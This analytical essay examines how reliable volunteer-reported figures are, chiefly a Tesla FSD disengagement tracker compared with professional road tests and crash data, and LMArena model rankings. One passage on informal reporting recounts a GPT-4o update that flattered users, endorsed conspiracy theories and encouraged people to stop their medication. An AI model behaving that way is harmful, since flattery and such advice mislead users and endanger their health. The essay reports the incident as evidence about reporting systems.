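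Bias analysis is most useful when it shows how large an error would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The tracker shows a 4.4-fold gain between versions 13.2 and 14. If drivers logged 80% of critical takeovers on the old version but only 50% on the new one, and *p* stayed the same, the real improvement would be 2.7-fold. Logging would have had to fall from 80% to 18% to erase the improvement. A drop that steep seems unlikely among people who volunteered to keep a log, so the claim that the software improved is much better supported than any particular number of miles.

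### Measuring the reporting errors

Researchers could replace these guesses with measurements. The second share, *p*, is easier to check. Reviewers who don't know the software version could watch dashcam footage of 100 takeovers that drivers had logged as critical. If they agreed that 90 were critical, the 95% interval for *p* would run from about 83% to 95%. They would still have to guess what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over, so at least two people should judge each clip.

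Estimating *s* takes more work, because it means finding takeovers that nobody logged. To measure a share near 60% to within ten percentage points, researchers need about 90 truly critical takeovers. At one per 1,300 miles, that requires about 117,000 miles of driving, or 6,500 drives of 18 miles. Watching footage of all those drives would take thousands of hours.

Automatic logging of takeovers, which some community projects already do, would make the job manageable. On version 14.3, about 35% of logged drives had at least one disengagement of any kind. Reviewers would therefore need to watch at least 2,300 short clips, which would take about 40 hours at one minute each. Drivers should agree to the audit in advance but not know which weeks it covers, or they might log more carefully than usual.

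Tesla could supply the same information with far less effort. For any contributor who gave permission, it could publish how many takeovers they had blamed on a safety problem when the car prompted them for a reason. Comparing that number with the contributor's tracker entries would show how many of those takeovers were missing from the tracker, but not whether the contributor had judged the events correctly, since both records would come from the same person.

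Arena's agent rankings would benefit from a similar audit, because users sometimes approve work that later turns out to be broken. Suppose users mark 70% of model A's tasks and 66% of model B's as done. If 12% of A's approved tasks and 5% of B's are broken, the true success rates are 61.6% and 62.7%, so B is slightly better. If both models had the same error rate, A would still be ahead. Arena could have specialists check a few hundred approved tasks per model, particularly for models whose failures are hard to notice.

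### Related work on reports about AI

The nearest published work concerns other kinds of AI reports. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose public systems, modelled partly on VAERS, in which people report problems with a particular AI product and an organization looks for patterns in the reports. They know of no such public system in mainstream use. They distinguish these systems from LMArena, which mainly ranks models rather than finding specific faults.

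Informal reporting has worked at least once. In April 2025, users complained on social media that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made it flatter them, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. But flattery affected nearly everyone and made for entertaining posts, and a fault that affected only a small group or was dull to read about might never have attracted enough attention.

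Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, draw conclusions without knowing the exact reporting rate by comparing a group's share of the reports with its share of the population. If the group is over-represented by a factor of β, and its ratio of reports to real harms is at most *b* times the average, then its true risk is at least β/*b* times the average. In tests on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, the method identified groups already known to suffer disproportionate harm.

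A tracker could use the same reasoning. Suppose owners of older Teslas drive 20% of FSD miles but submit 40% of the critical reports, so β is 2. If they report failures at most 1.5 times as readily as the average owner, their true failure rate is at least a third higher than average. If they might report twice as readily, that alone could explain their extra reports. To make this correction, the tracker would need Tesla to supply the group's share of all FSD miles.

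Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, come closest to a quantitative bias analysis. They argue that a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report harm, how widely they use the systems and how often use causes harm. Their main example is chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, in conversations with American users seeking support.

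The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. An AI tool estimated that the 2024 entries represented two cases and the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries that each described many cases.

The researchers therefore built separate estimates from data on chatbot use and from OpenAI's published figures. They estimated that harmful responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The share of these conversations with harmful responses fell from 60% to 33%.

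Mengesha and colleagues ran a simulation that assumed each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each usage estimate by a factor of 1.5. Use rose while harm per conversation fell in 58.6% of the runs, both rose in 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% were inconclusive. These percentages depend on the error factors, which the researchers chose by judgement. The simulation also treated errors in harm and usage as independent, although the harm estimates were calculated from the usage estimates and would share many of their errors. Linking the two would probably make the fall in harm per conversation look more certain, unless OpenAI's figures are a poor guide to other companies' chatbots.

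## How volunteer figures compare with independent tests and crash records

Another way to check a volunteer figure is to compare it with someone else's measurement of the same product. For FSD, the other sources are a professional road test, Tesla's collision counts, the evidence Tesla gave European regulators, and the crash reports that carmakers file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The published rates range from one event every 13 miles to one every 5 million miles.

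### A professional road test

In 2024 the vehicle-testing firm AMCI drove a Tesla Model 3 for more than 1,000 miles on Full Self-Driving versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3. Its drivers intervened 75 times, about once every 13 miles. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions* compared this with the tracker's data from more than 14,000 miles on version 12.5.1. Owners logged one disengagement of any kind every 31 miles and one critical disengagement every 174 miles.

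Chance can't explain either gap, because 75 takeovers in 1,000 miles are compatible with a true rate of one every 11 to 17 miles. The definitions probably explain much of the difference. AMCI Testing's *Far from perfect results underscore a growing need for regulatory standards* (2024) says that drivers had to take over whenever FSD put the occupants or anyone else at risk. That resembles the tracker's definition of a critical disengagement, and AMCI's rate was 13 times the owners' rate for those. But AMCI also complained that the car began to leave the left lane only 0.2 miles before a freeway exit, which an owner might well log as a non-critical lane problem. AMCI's rate was only 2.3 times the owners' rate for all disengagements, and harder routes or stricter drivers could easily explain that gap.

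AMCI sells vehicle evaluations, and the publicity from releasing these results shortly before Tesla's robotaxi event in October 2024 served its business. It used the results to call for a regulated definition of an intervention. Still, the comparison with the tracker supports its argument that intervention figures mean little without a shared definition.

AMCI has since tested newer software over another 1,000 miles, in fair weather. *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026) reports that AMCI found dramatic improvements in vehicle control but persistent mistakes in choosing routes and lanes. The tracker's results match both findings. Its critical figure rose about elevenfold between version 12.5.1 and version 14, and Roth lists lanes and navigation as the two main failure categories. Cannon reports no new intervention rate, so AMCI's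 retest supports the direction of the tracker's trend but not its size.

The agreement may not hold from one update to the next. Reuters (2026) interviewed former Tesla employees who labelled driving videos in an office where large screens showed miles between interventions. One said the number "would go up and down like the stock market", with no consistent improvement. Four said managers often started projects in response to news stories or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. Tesla may therefore fix the faults that owners publicize sooner than it fixes others.

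### Why the figures differ so widely

| Event counted | Miles per event |
|---|---|
| Takeovers by AMCI's drivers, versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3 | 13 |
| All disengagements on the tracker, version 12.5.1 | 31 |
| Critical disengagements on the tracker, version 12.5.1 | 174 |
| Critical disengagements on the tracker, version 14 | 1,950 |
| Driver interventions, by Tesla's count in August 2026 | over 25,000 |
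| Crashes of Tesla's robotaxis, to January 2026 | 57,000 |
| Major collisions with FSD (Supervised) | 5.3 million |

A critical disengagement is meant to show what the car would have done alone, while the crash rate under supervision depends on both the car and the driver. Suppose that once every 2,000 miles the car makes a mistake that would cause a serious crash, and the driver corrects 999 out of every 1,000 such mistakes. The car will then crash once per 2 million miles. If the driver becomes less attentive and corrects only 990, crashes will be ten times as common with the same software.

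Crash figures also depend on how severe a crash must be to count. The blogger dshr (2026) cites an estimate of one crash per 57,000 miles for Tesla's robotaxis, or about 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, all with a safety monitor. Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles covers only "major collisions", in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. Robotaxis also drive mainly on city streets, while 63% of FSD miles in North America in 2025 were on highways.

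High pass rates can also be consistent with frequent takeovers. In Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities, FSD passed over 99% of more than 230,000 encounters with features such as traffic lights and roundabouts, and none of the failures was safety-critical. If each encounter has a 1% chance of failure, a drive with 30 encounters has a 26% chance of at least one failure. That is compatible with a tracker recording takeovers in about a third of drives.

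### Tesla's collision figures

Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, the counts behind the last row of the table. How good this rate is depends on the comparison group.

According to Tesla's filing for European regulators, cars using FSD in North America had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles from January to October 2025, or one per 5.0 million miles. Teslas driven manually with active safety features had 12,668 in 25 billion miles, or one per 2.0 million.

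| FSD compared with | Times as many miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla's estimate of the US average | about 7 |
| Older Teslas without active safety features | 5.9 |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | 2.5 |
| The same, with FSD's rates applied to the manual cars' mix of roads | 1.9 |

The comparison with the US average is the weakest. Reuters found that Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed, many of which don't trigger an airbag. A University of Michigan researcher rechecked an earlier claim that Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average driver. Using airbag crashes for both groups, the researcher found that they went about three times as far. Teslas are also 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all US vehicles, and newer cars of most brands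 have safety features that older ones lack.

Tesla says it chose the federal database on towed vehicles because, of those it considered, that one best matches the severity of its major collisions. It doesn't explain why it left out the airbag counts that Reuters found in the federal data. Tesla also split the US average between highways and other roads using the proportions in its own manually driven fleet, so its "US average" for highways is not a measurement of other people's cars. Tesla does make one good point in its favor, which is that police never hear of many crashes, whereas its cars report theirs automatically.

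Tesla rightly considers the comparison within its own fleet the most valid. The advantage of 1.9 that remains after adjusting for road type is too large to be luck. But drivers choose when to switch FSD on, and the daily counts suggest that this could matter. In manual highway driving, the variance in daily collisions was 3.7 times what it would be if collisions were independent, while on other roads it was close to what chance predicts. Snow or storms hitting many highways at once could cause this. If drivers avoid FSD on such days, it looks safer than it is. FSD had only about one major highway collision every two days, too few to show whether its collisions clustered in the same way.

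Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the software was on at any point in the last five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The choice of window affects FSD's rate far more than the manual rate. Moving 100 collisions from manual to FSD would raise FSD's count by 26% and lower the manual count by less than 1%. Erasing FSD's adjusted advantage would take moving about 340, nearly as many as Tesla attributed to FSD in the first place, so the five-second rule alone is unlikely to explain that advantage.

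Both sides have interests in this dispute. Tesla's $1.6 trillion market value depends heavily on the promise of self-driving, and the company keeps the underlying crash records secret. Waymo is a competitor whose methods Reuters describes as more rigorous. It compares its cars with human-driven ones in the same cities, adjusts for road type and publishes with outside researchers. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a frequent critic of Tesla, approves of the company counting crashes regardless of blame but considers its comparison figure overstated.

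### The European evidence

Tesla has newer collision data from Europe, where its customers began using FSD in April 2026. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026), a report on a site for electric-car enthusiasts, lists 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres driven with FSD by August 24. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 627 collisions in 1,296 million kilometres, a rate 4.1 times as high.

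The road mix again exaggerates FSD's advantage. If FSD had collided at the manual cars' rates on highways and on other roads, it would have had about 40 collisions over the same distance. It had 12, which is 3.4 times fewer, with a 95% interval from about 1.9 to 6.5. The result therefore agrees with the North American data, but 12 collisions are too few to show that FSD does better in Europe than in North America.

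An earlier version of the same figures shows how quickly such small counts change. In late July, Tesla reported an advantage of 5.2, with no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres. The electric-car site zecar advised readers to treat the result with caution. Four weeks later, there had been three collisions. By the rule of three, the July data were consistent with a rate as high as one collision per 14 million kilometres, and the August rate of one per 22 million is well within that limit.

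These data support an application for approval across the European Union. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported a delay, and a meeting to consider the application is now due on December 15, 2026. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026) revealed that Tesla had earlier sent its US safety claims to Dutch and Swedish officials. The Dutch regulator, RDW, which approved FSD in April, replied that it runs its own tests and does not rely on marketing claims. Alvarez's *No, Reuters, Tesla FSD Supervised's safety is not "misleading"* (2026) defended the approval for the same reason.

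RDW's independent work would be the best answer to doubts about Tesla's figures, but outsiders can't fully examine it. Tesla has pressed the agency since 2024 to keep documents from the review secret, according to emails Reuters obtained. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* that Tesla also pushed RDW to scale the review back and objected to a €365,000 bill. A spokesman for the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for verification.

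### Crash reports to NHTSA

Carmakers must tell NHTSA about certain crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within the previous 30 seconds. These reports don't depend on a driver's enthusiasm, but they share some of the weaknesses of volunteer data.

The reports lack mileage, and they are also uneven. A company whose cars send crash data automatically, as Tesla's do, will learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain, so Tesla's count looks worse than its rivals'. But a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, and Senator Markey's office warned in a published letter that Tesla's own statistics may miss some of the worst crashes for this reason. According to the letter, NHTSA describes its reports as an early warning of defects, not as a basis for comparing companies. Drug regulators say much the same about voluntary reports of side effects.

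Tesla's redactions remove most of what an outsider could learn from a single case. In October 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described a crash that killed a Pennsylvania school board member. Tesla's filing confirmed that driver assistance was engaged but withheld the details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three similar filings in November. "Engaged" can refer to either Autopilot or FSD, and it does not establish that the software caused the crash.

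NHTSA's investigations are more informative than its crash counts. One investigation covers dozens of cases in which cars using FSD failed to stop for red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. The tracker lists both errors as examples of critical disengagements, so the two sources match on the kinds of failure that occur, but not on how often they occur.

### 2,700 critical disengagements per crash

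Roth tried to connect the tracker with the crash figures. Dividing 5.3 million miles per major collision by 1,950 miles per critical disengagement gives about 2,700 critical disengagements per major collision.

The two numbers cover different kinds of driving. The collisions come from Tesla's whole North American fleet over several software versions, with most of the miles on highways. The disengagements come from a few hundred volunteers using version 14, and according to Roth, about 62% of the tracker's miles are in cities. With Tesla's own figure of 25,000 miles per intervention, the ratio would be about 210.

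Even a ratio from perfectly matched data could not show how the car would perform alone, because that depends on how many of the takeovers prevented a crash:

unsupervised crash rate = C + q × D

Here C is the crash rate under supervision, D is the rate of critical disengagements, and *q* is the share of those disengagements that would otherwise have ended in a major crash. The formula assumes that all other crashes would still happen. Roth's two figures give these results:

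| Share of critical takeovers that prevented a major crash | Miles per major crash without supervision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 million |
| 1 in 100 | 188,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 19,400 |
| All | 1,950 |

The ratio is 2,700 in every row. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had one major collision per 2.0 million miles. To match that rate, the unsupervised car would need a *q* below about 1 in 1,600. Nobody outside Tesla can measure *q*, but the company could estimate it by simulating what each car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

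The ratio of critical disengagements to major collisions is also unstable. In the comparison that Musk praised in January 2025, highway miles per critical disengagement rose from 85 to 724. In Tesla's data, major collisions per highway mile were 17% higher in 2025 than in 2024, an increase small enough to be chance. They would have fallen to about an eighth of their earlier rate if they had declined in proportion to critical disengagements. The ratio on highways therefore dropped from roughly 117,000 critical disengagements per major collision to 12,000.

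Drivers had probably been catching nearly all of the old software's highway mistakes, so the crash rate barely changed when the software made fewer. Off the highway, the tracker's city figure rose from 21 to 40 miles, and Tesla's miles per major collision rose by a factor of 1.7. The collision data therefore give some independent support for the direction of the tracker's trend in city driving, but neither confirm nor refute it on highways.

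### A forecast for 2031

Roth also predicts when FSD will be reliable enough to drive without supervision. Roth fits an exponential curve to six tracker figures, from 128 miles per critical disengagement on version 10.12.2 to 1,950 on version 14, and finds that the figure doubles every 0.97 years. The target is 30,000 city miles between disengagements, which Roth gives as Waymo's approximate level when it removed its safety drivers. Roth converts this to 48,000 miles on all roads, which is 24.6 times the current figure. FSD would need about 4.6 doublings to get there, which the curve puts in 2031.

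Roth says the extrapolations all use a ratio of 2,700 critical disengagements per major crash, but this calculation doesn't need it. The ratio can't stay fixed. At 48,000 miles per critical disengagement, it would imply one major crash per 130 million miles, about 65 times better than manually driven Teslas. No car could achieve that, because other drivers would still hit it.

The date has other problems. The newest point gets about half of the total weight, and it is higher than the separate figures for versions 14.2 and 14.3 only because it includes the disputed peak of version 14.1. The conversion from 30,000 to 48,000 miles assumes that highway driving causes no disengagements, which makes the target too high. A difference in drivers could matter much more, because Waymo's figure came from trained safety drivers, and AMCI's professionals took control 13 times as often as owners logged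 a critical disengagement. If Waymo's drivers were equally strict, the target for owners would be 13 times higher, which would move the date back by more than three and a half years.

Roth gives 2033 as the conservative date but also says that the plausible values for 2032 span two orders of magnitude. The low end of that range would be roughly 10,000 to 15,000 miles, far below the target, so 2033 isn't conservative enough. The tracker's history is good evidence that the software has improved, but six data points from changing groups of volunteers aren't enough to predict when the driver can be removed.

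### Arena rankings and other tests

Individual arena votes agree fairly well with expert judgement when one model is clearly better. Chiang and colleagues had experts judge some early arena battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. The voters agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Those models were easier to tell apart than today's leading models are.

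Whole rankings can also agree closely, but a high correlation is weak evidence about the order of neighbouring models. ArenaHard has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. If models' scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, that correlation would still allow a typical disagreement of about 17 points per model, and a seven-point lead on one measure would be reversed on the other nearly 40% of the time. ArenaHard is also only partly independent, since its questions come from Arena's visitors.

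The recruited sample in Petrova and colleagues' study is more independent. It agreed with Arena's voters on the best model, which is evidence that the top of the ranking reflects what people like.

The agreement weakens when the other test measures something besides preference, as Arena's own fact-checking showed for accuracy. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, training on Arena examples improved a model's results on ArenaHard but not on a test of knowledge. Arena's indexes can also disagree. Claude Fable came ninth on the safety index, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the coding index. The indexes appeared several weeks apart and may cover different versions of Claude Fable, but a company choosing an agent could draw opposite conclusions from them.

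Arena's ranking is therefore reliable for wide gaps in preference, doubtful for narrow ones and a poor substitute for tests of accuracy or safety. Its scores are relative, so they can't be checked against a failure rate. A better test of the ranking would give the ten leading models several hundred tasks with verifiable results, such as writing programs that must pass hidden tests, and ask arena visitors to vote on the same outputs without seeing the results. The share of votes that went to the working program would show how well visitors' preferences track success.
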